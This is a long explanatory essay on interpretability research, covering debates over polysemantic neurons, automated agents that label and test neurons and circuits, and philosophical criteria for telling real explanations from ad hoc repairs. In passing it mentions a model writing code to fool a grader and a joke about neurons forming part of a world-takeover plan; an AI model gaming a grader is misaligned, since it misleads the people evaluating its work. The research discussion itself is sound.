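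If a dog and a bridge are both present, the neurons' activities are 0.19 and 0.59. The weighted sum is then 0.19 for "dog" and for "bridge" but 0.62 for "apple", so the network detects an apple and misses the dog and the bridge. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

A researcher who labelled neuron 1 from its strongest responses would call it a dog neuron, then find that it also responds weakly to apples and rain. The network doesn't use anything that dogs, apples and rain have in common, but the researcher could still cover all three with the label "things you might meet on an autumn walk".

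If superposition causes the exceptions, researchers should stop looking for a better label and study combinations of neurons instead. Anthropic (2023) took this view when it introduced its work on SAEs, writing that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. However, researchers could use superposition to explain almost any exception. If unit 4e:55 turned out to respond to teapots, a researcher could say that it represents teapots too.

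### A V shape

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped describe the neuron and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed a single label for it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the field misread its main examples of polysemantic neurons. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he writes that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron".

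A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also forms a V. Press reports describe further images that Cammarata uses:

- The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.
- Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train.
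- It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Round shapes suppress the neuron. This supports the V label, because a neuron that only detected cats and cars would have no obvious reason to respond less to round things. The pool table and the train also support the label, since neither is a cat or a car. All these images would be stronger evidence if someone had used the label to choose them before checking the neuron's response, because a researcher who starts from images that activate the neuron can often find a V somewhere in them.

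Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. The revision weakens the original claim if it means that the neuron needs both a V shape and something specific to cats or cars. That reading would make the whiskers and shiny metal in the generated images less surprising, but it would be harder to explain why the neuron responds to a pool table. The original claim stands if the revision only means that cats and cars are common examples of V shapes.

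Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that respond to the same pose in different objects, such as cars and dogs. He also withdraws *Zoom In*'s main evidence for superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that form.

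Cammarata attributes the most confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mainly to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After he made ordinary architectural improvements and retrained the model on the same data at the same size, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons responded to broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than to unrelated ones. If superposition were the cause, smaller models should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts, so this tests the theory better than relabelling neuron 4e:55 would. But the result depends partly on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as interpretable.

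### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining exceptions to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its first meaning to a related one, and from there to another. In his example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

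Another language-model neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and when he translated the Bengali he found "pr" there too. This case is more convincing than the V shape in one respect, because the label "pr" is narrow enough that he could check for it in the decoded text without stretching its meaning.

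A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each end as a separate "pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, he estimates the following shares of poles.

| Type of pole | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

He warns that these numbers depend on what counts as a single thing and on how strong a response must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool sometimes reported unrelated functions for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

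The OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. The OpenAI figure is for GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since rechecked a random sample of 500 of that model's 307,200 neurons and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. Sampling error would usually shift that estimate by no more than four points. Since the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

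### Testing the new labels

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Cammarata is also an author, but the paper studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It lists three ways the case for neurons could have failed: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict their activity.

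Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts of the model they studied, on every run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports ignoring many of the weak responses that don't fit a label, although the average could hide damage on rare inputs. They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others, but they acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

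Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested what someone could do with them:

- A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description recovered 73% of the performance that the test could restore after ablation.
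- The descriptions helped to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A description as vague as "something about the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. A small error rate also matters a lot for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 passages in a million, and predictions based on the description are right for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The neuron would be correctly predicted to fire on 950 passages and wrongly predicted to fire on 49,950, so only about 2% of the predictions that it fires would be right.

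The other two results are harder to achieve with a vague label. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any existing passage requires knowing fairly precisely what the neuron responds to. But such text doesn't show what else might activate the neuron, and the 73% applies only when the neuron is strongly active, so there could still be exceptions among weaker responses.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic got rid of some exceptions by labelling what a neuron does instead of what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the model's running total, multiplied by its current activity. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases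 the neuron makes "John" a more likely output. An automated label based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

"Adds John" is an unusually good replacement label because it is more specific than either topic it connects. It also gives a clear prediction for any new prompt that activates the neuron in the same way, such as one about the second president of the United States.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron could still add one concept when its activity is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples,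 so their labels were useful on new text even if they weren't exact.

### What the critics dispute

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. If "one main job, often with small related offshoots" can include almost any second meaning, we can learn little about the model from the 90% estimate.

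Nanda also doubts that labels for single neurons would give a complete picture. Even a perfect label for each neuron would leave out what the neurons do in combination. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could together form part of a plan to take over the world.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two more objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, one of Huang's co-authors, said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

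The companion paper appeared after Potts made his criticism, and its tests address part of that criticism. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right. Even a short label for every neuron or feature may leave out most of what is needed to understand a network.

### Has the broader label explained the exceptions?

A broader label can cover more exceptions because it identifies what they share or because it covers nearly every input. Researchers can tell these cases apart by also counting the inputs that the label covers but the neuron doesn't respond to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that neuron 4e:55 fires strongly on 100 of 10,000 images, and people who haven't seen its responses mark which images each of three labels covers.

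| Label | Images it covers | Covered images that activate the neuron | Share of the 100 responses covered | Share of covered images that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces and car fronts | 400 | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| V-shaped outlines | 200 | 95 | 95% | 48% |
| Pointed things | 4,000 | 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

"Pointed things" covers every input that activates the neuron, but someone using it to predict the neuron's response would be wrong nearly every time. "V-shaped outlines" covers more of those inputs than the original label and allows more accurate predictions, so here it would be a real improvement.

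The labels for neuron 4e:55 have become less distinct. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying pointy objects, yet many dobermanns have a narrow muzzle and upright, pointed ears. The fact that the neuron did not respond to a dobermann's face therefore seems to count against "pointy". Whether it also counts against "V shape" depends on which outlines qualify, and researchers would have to settle that before looking at the result. The cat legs in the original description raise the same problem, since two legs can form a V in one photograph and stand parallel in the next.

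The most informative images separate the V shape from the animal or the car:

| Image | If the neuron detects cats and cars separately | If it detects a V shape |
|---|---|---|
| A cat's face with its usual outline | Fires | Fires |
| The same face, edited to be round but with eyes and whiskers intact | Fires | Silent or suppressed |
| A folded sheet of paper with a V-shaped outline | Silent | Fires |
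| The same sheet cut into a circle | Silent | Silent or suppressed |

If the neuron responds only when an image has both the outline and the whiskers, neither simple label is right, and the weaker reading of Cammarata's revision would fit best. Researchers could also examine the neuron's inputs. A V-shape detector should get much of its input from earlier neurons that respond to the same edges in cats, cars and paper. Separate inputs from whisker detectors and headlight detectors would support the older account, even if every image contained a V.

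Researchers also need to measure how easily people see a common theme in unrelated images. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he spotted the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. The pattern might be obvious, or people might be able to find a V in almost any set of photographs. Researchers could mix the top images from two randomly chosen neurons and ask people to find a shared property. If people propose convincing labels for half of these random mixtures, a convincing label for a real neuron is weak evidence that the label is correct.

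Recursive generalization needs a different test, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas. If the neuron developed this way, it should have responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself", and researchers can check this with copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the neuron responded to "do it yourself" first, or picked up both meanings at random points, the chain from "iy" would be an explanation invented afterwards.

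## Can the revising be automated?

A researcher can test an explanation of one neuron by hand, but GPT-2 XL alone has 307,200 neurons. Several groups have therefore built systems in which a language model proposes an explanation, tests it on new inputs and revises it when it fails.

### Scoring a label by simulation

The OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons was an early version of this. It used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to test them (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). GPT-4 wrote each label in the usual way, from the 20 texts out of 50,000 that activated the neuron most. To score a label, the researchers gave a second copy of GPT-4 only the label and had it predict the neuron's activity on each token of an evaluation text (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). The score was the correlation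 between the predicted and real activity.

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Here are some invented values for a neuron that responds to snow:

| | rain | turned | to | snow | overnight | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | |
| Predicted from the label "snow" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
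| Predicted from the label "weather" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.53 |

"Weather" scores lower only because this text also mentions rain. If snow were the only weather it mentioned, the two labels would get the same score. According to the project's list of contributions, Leo Gao was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels were too broad.

To correct this, the researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples, such as a sentence about rain. They measured the neuron's real activity on these and had GPT-4 revise the label to fit. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI said that revision raised the scores, but not by how much. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

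The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping a label and changing the thing it describes. They started from a random direction in the model's activity, labelled it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated this. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. But a direction chosen because it fits a label isn't necessarily one the model uses.

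OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on unfamiliar text, because it describes only a correlation between text and activity.

### Agents that design their own tests

Later systems let a language model choose which experiments to run. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for studying vision models that can generate and edit pictures. A test of the V-shape label would need this ability. The agents that wrote neuron descriptions for Cammarata's companion paper belong to the same line of work.

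In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system that automatically revises explanations of SAE features. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, and the system measures whether it does. If the feature responds strongly, the system accepts the explanation, and if it responds partially, the system refines the explanation. If the result contradicts the explanation, the system at first treats the test as faulty and writes another text. It rejects the explanation only after repeated failures.

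Some revisions clearly changed what the label claims. The website Neuronpedia publishes automatic labels for SAE features, and Han and colleagues used its single-pass method as their baseline. This method labeled one feature in Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no response, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature had a label about locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed that the feature responds to locks in several programming languages, but not to a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

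Han and colleagues tested 120 features in three models, ten in each of 12 layers. They measured how reliably text written from a label activated the feature, and how well the label predicted the feature's activity on held-out text. Averaged over the 12 layers, the first score rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and the second from 0.64 to 0.71.

The smaller gain is the better guide to how much the labels improved. SAGE writes texts to activate the feature throughout its loop, so it should get better at that. A label that is too narrow can also do well on the first measure. For example, if the feature responded to every negative contraction, a label that mentioned only "can't" would still lead to texts that activate it.

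*Multi-shot AutoInterp* also revises labels after experiments on new text, and reports a 7.7% improvement on SAE features that are hard to interpret. *NeuronScope* (2026) automates splitting labels as well as revising them. It breaks a neuron's label into separate conditions, groups the similar ones, and treats each group as a separate meaning to explain.

### An agent for explaining circuits

A circuit needs more than labels for its parts, because the explanation also has to say what each part contributes to the task. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE for this. It starts with a circuit that researchers have already found and works through the components one at a time:

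1. **Observe.** The agent plans how to examine the component, then writes and runs code to inspect its attention or activity.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role for the component.
3. **Validate.** It designs and runs an intervention, such as an ablation or an interchange intervention, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. Its instructions are to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.
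4. **Revise.** If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent goes back to the second step with the refuted hypothesis added to its prompt. The prompt tells it to address why the hypothesis failed.

The agent gets three attempts per component. If all three fail, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. At the end, it puts each component in one of five categories, describes its role in a sentence, and works out what task the whole circuit performs.

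Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. The correct role of each component was known because these were compiled networks, which other researchers had retrained to look more like ordinary ones. The tasks include counting, sorting and computing the running fraction of "x" characters, a task Miller and colleagues also used.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared HyVE's descriptions with the correct ones. They gave each component description 0, 0.5 or 1, and marked each task description right or wrong. The researchers always used the lower of the two scores. On a sample of ten tasks, these scores agreed well with those of human judges. Four different models took turns running the agent:

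| Model running HyVE | Correct category | Description score | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look. Two of the categories apply only to attention heads and three only to MLPs. Someone who always chose the most common category for each type of component would be right 64% of the time without running any experiments.

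The agents went wrong mostly in validating their first hypotheses rather than in forming them. Khan and colleagues examined 17 components by hand, and for the three strongest models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best validation experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of mistakes with array shapes or software tools. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis.

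The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They used their own interventions to work out reference roles for the circuit's ten components. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had the best description and task scores on the small networks, got one correct, two partly correct and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer merely because the component's activity correlated with the answer. Success on compiled networks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on real ones.

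### Better explanations or better wording?

One of Claude's revisions on the addition circuit was useful because it predicted a result that Claude had not yet seen. Claude first proposed that head 16.1, which attends to the third number, was a main route for carrying that number to the end of the prompt. Ablating the head should then have lowered the model's accuracy, but it didn't. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 are missing. If so, ablating all three heads should lower accuracy further than ablating only those two, and accuracy did fall significantly further. Without this new prediction, the second hypothesis could easily have been an excuse for the first one's failure.

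To measure more generally how much validation helps, Khan and colleagues reran HyVE without it, so the agent's first hypothesis became its final one.

| Model running HyVE | Description score, without → with validation | Correct task, without → with validation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 60% → 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 65% → 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.53 → 0.59 | 69% → 83% |
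| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.24 → 0.25 | 24% → 25% |

The full system leaves a hypothesis unchanged if it passes its first test, so most of any gain should come from the components where the agent revised. Because the judges compared each description with a known role, better wording alone shouldn't have helped much. Revision therefore seems to have modestly improved the substance of Claude's and Gemini's explanations. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, and GPT-5.4's three-point gain on the task is within the variation the researchers saw when they repeated runs on a subset of the tasks.

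The description scores are more informative than the task scores, because an agent can often guess the task from examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues showed this by giving 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases, it never loaded the network.

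In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from repeated revision. Their Claude Opus 4.1 agent averaged 4.5 rounds of hypotheses and experiments per component on six published circuit analyses. Its explanations matched the human ones about as well as those of a system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' comparison, the simpler system also received the results of interventions and lacked only the ability to choose further experiments.

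### Stopping at the first hypothesis that passes

One criticism of these systems is that they stop too early. HyVE moves to the next component as soon as a test supports its hypothesis, so a weak test can end the search with a false explanation.

This might happen with the network that computes the running fraction of "x" characters. One of its heads attends equally to all the characters so far and averages a signal that is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else. After "c", "x" and "a", the average is 1/3. An agent correctly proposed that the head computes the fraction, but added that it attends mostly to the "x" characters. It planned to test this by ablating the head and seeing how the output changed. Ablation should damage the output whichever way the head attends, so the plan couldn't detect the mistake. Forcing the head to attend equally to every character would have been a better test, because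 it should change nothing if the head takes a simple average.

Repeated attempts make weak tests worse, just as having five circuits to choose from makes a lucky match more likely. If three false hypotheses each have an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 66%. With a stricter test that false hypotheses pass only 5% of the time, it falls to about 14%. (Running every attempt on the same prompts adds a further risk, that of fitting the explanation to those prompts.)

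Developers can make the tests harder to pass. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it. These are more effective at refuting overly broad labels. For the "can't" feature, "I won't go" is a far better test than a sentence about gardening.

Khan and colleagues recommend using agents to assist researchers, accepting an explanation only after it passes a causal test, and leaving failed or incomplete experiments visible for human review. This is reasonable, but it saves less labour than full automation would. Reviewers may also disagree. Two people who rated HyVE's work agreed closely on whether its final explanations were right, but only moderately on how well its experiments tested its hypotheses.

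### Circuits the agent may already know

Another criticism is that an agent may remember the answer. The IOI circuit has been public since 2022, and a language model trained on papers about it could describe the name mover heads without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised at least one of the analyses they tested it on. The model could also guess others from superficial clues. This makes their comparison hard to interpret, because extra experiments add little if an agent can recall or guess the published answer.

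Khan and colleagues took several precautions against memorisation. They left the two IOI tasks out of their benchmark, and most of the other networks perform tasks that the literature on circuits has hardly discussed. The paper describing Llama's addition circuit appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the models they used. These precautions make memorisation a less likely explanation of HyVE's results, but a researcher still can't tell from them whether an agent would have corrected a famous explanation such as IOI.

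Published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head. Haklay and colleagues' agent didn't consistently find this pattern, so the researchers checked the head on 150 pieces of varied text. It gave its highest weight to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Grading an agent against the published label would have penalized it for noticing that the label fails on new inputs. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no expert answer. It tests descriptions by checking whether components said to do the same job can replace one another.

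### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

A more independent check is whether interpretability tools help an agent predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran this check in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

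The researchers used these measured results to test other agents. Each agent read a transcript of the original behaviour and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change it. Some agents could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activity. One was an SAE, and the other two described the activity in words. None of the tools improved the estimates over reading the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor agents, and trying to get the agents to use the tools better did not change it.

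The tools sometimes helped. In the coding case, one tool's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the agent. They usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

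This is evidence against treating a description of a model's activity as an explanation of its behaviour, but much weaker evidence against circuits. The agents could read the activity but not change it, so they couldn't run the ablations and interchange interventions that let HyVE correct its account of head 16.1. They also had no tested circuit for the behaviour. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. But they add that failure on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for harder ones, and that causal claims based on these tools should be treated only as suggestive.

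Good predictions don't require a mechanistic explanation either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of the prompt edits, and both became substantially better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, even in a setting the training had not covered. A mechanistic explanation would have to yield better predictions than both the transcript and that kind of trained predictor. For the addition circuit, researchers could give one agent HyVE's description and another only a list of Llama's past answers, then compare how well each predicts Llama's mistakes on new sums.

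## How can a real improvement be told from an ad hoc repair?

Researchers who revise an explanation after a failure have already seen the inputs that caused it, so the new version will almost always fit those inputs. An ad hoc repair fits them too, but it makes no new predictions that other researchers can check. Suppose a researcher learns that the IOI circuit does badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces. Making an exception for kisses and necklaces would account for only those failures. The hypothesis that another head becomes active in romantic sentences would also predict that the circuit will do badly on sentences about valentines, and that adding the head will help there.

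### Failed predictions in other sciences

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and on other theories, so when it fails, the scientist knows that something is wrong but not what. When researchers test a proposed circuit, these other assumptions include the choice of ablation and the formula for faithfulness.

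Scientists can always save a hypothesis by changing another assumption. The philosopher Karl Popper accepted such a change only if it made the theory as a whole easier to refute. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet. They calculated where it should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the calculations, later proposed another planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist. Although the second proposal was wrong, neither was ad hoc in Popper's sense, because a search of the sky could count against both.

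Imre Lakatos compared ways of reacting to counterexamples in mathematics. One theorem says that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One reaction is to say that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. He preferred to go through the proof and find the step that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible here because the surface consists of two separate pieces. Adding the condition that this step must be possible excludes the hollow cube because the proof doesn't work for it. The same condition also excludes a picture frame, for which the result is 0.

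Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who study how biologists discover mechanisms, recommend finding out which stage of a mechanism has failed before changing the account of it. In one of Darden's examples, from early genetics, Mendel's account predicted that crossing certain yellow mice would produce three yellow offspring for every one of another colour. Breeders got only two, because a quarter of the embryos inherit the yellow gene from both parents and die before birth. Biologists kept Mendel's account of inheritance and added a later stage at which some embryos die. This repair implied smaller litters than usual and dead embryos in the mothers, and biologists confirmed both.

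### Could the explanation have absorbed anything?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply ideas like these to interpretability. They accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could fail. Among explanations that meet this condition, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data the researcher didn't have when devising the explanation), and being hard to vary.

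This last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is refuted by the fact that Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But a believer could easily change the myth so that Demeter's grief affects one hemisphere at a time. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, can't be adjusted so easily. If Greece and Australia had winter in the same months, no small change to the tilt would explain why.

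Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data the researcher fitted it to. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers its score. Adding an exception for kisses would make the IOI explanation more accurate but also more complex, so it would improve the score only if the gain in accuracy outweighed the added complexity.

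They also adapt a measure of ad hocness from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. If H is the hypothesis a researcher adds to explain awkward data, then:

ad hocness = P(H) − P(H, given the explanation and background knowledge)

Ad hocness is positive when what researchers already believe makes the added hypothesis, H, less likely. For example, the SAE feature that responds to words starting with S does not respond to "short". Suppose a researcher would normally give a 5% chance that such a feature skips a particular common word, but a 30% chance after learning that SAE training penalises using many features at once. With these invented numbers, ad hocness is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25, so the exception is acceptable.

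But the formula misses some arbitrary exceptions. Suppose the added hypothesis is that a feature ignores the word "Tuesday", and nothing in the explanation or background knowledge bears on this either way. The two probabilities are then equal and the ad hocness is 0, even though the exception is arbitrary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's verbal definition would catch this case, because it counts a hypothesis as ad hoc when the explanation and background knowledge give no evidence for it. Their formal condition is stricter and requires the probability to fall.

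### What an exception costs

The hard-to-vary formula becomes more concrete if we measure everything in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to write something down. The following example is invented. An explanation predicts a yes or a no for each of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong. A researcher could list the 40 as exceptions. The number of bits this takes is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of ways to choose 40 inputs out of 1,000:

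log₂(1,000 choose 40) ≈ 238 bits

Or the researcher could add a rule that takes 60 bits to state and leaves only 5 exceptions. Listing those takes another 43 bits.

| Revision | New rule | Exceptions left | Listing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every failure | 0 bits | 40 | 238 bits | 238 bits |
| Rule that covers most failures | 60 bits | 5 | 43 bits | 103 bits |
| Rule that covers few failures | 60 bits | 35 | 215 bits | 275 bits |

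The table leaves out the original explanation, whose length is the same in every row, and the number of exceptions, which would take about 10 bits per row to state. The rule in the second row saves more bits than it takes to state. The rule in the last row reduces the number of errors but makes the explanation longer than a plain list of failures would. A 60-bit rule has to remove at least 13 of the 40 exceptions to shorten the total.

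The saving is evidence of a real pattern because few sets of exceptions can be described so briefly. There are about 2²³⁸ possible sets of 40 exceptions, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ descriptions of 103 bits or less. If the failures were scattered at random, the chance that any description this short would fit them would be less than 1 in 2¹³⁴. So the 40 failures have something in common, though the rule describing what they share may still fail on other inputs.

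The weak point is the figure of 60 bits, because it depends on the language used to state the rule. "V-shaped outline", Cammarata's label for the cat and car neuron, is short in English but very long when defined in pixels. A researcher who can invent new terms can make any rule look short, so the terms have to be fixed before the comparison. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is still an open question how to measure simplicity in interpretability. They report that SAEs judged by description length, instead of by the number of active features, avoided some unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

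A shorter explanation also isn't necessarily easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in their companion paper that a compressed computer file is generally no easier to understand than the original. They add that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. A long list of exceptions may be justified in a guarantee about a safety-critical system but useless to someone who only wants to steer the model roughly.

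### Rivals that pass the same tests

Even when a short explanation fits every input, other explanations may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly on its own. Interpreting each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

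They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 such mappings onto the network's neurons between them.

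As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four operations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow the choice to one.

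These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many circuits can do the same job. The disagreement is harder to dismiss when two different algorithms both have perfect scores. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks are very different from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

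Testing on more than XOR's four basic inputs does not always separate rival explanations. Experiments in 2026 compared two subcircuits of an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each hidden layer. Both subcircuits were right on all four inputs. They were then tested with random noise added to the inputs, and with values far outside the training range, such as 10 instead of 1. Neither test clearly favoured either subcircuit. In a second network, trained almost without noise, the two tests favoured different subcircuits, with one doing better on noise and another on the unusual values.

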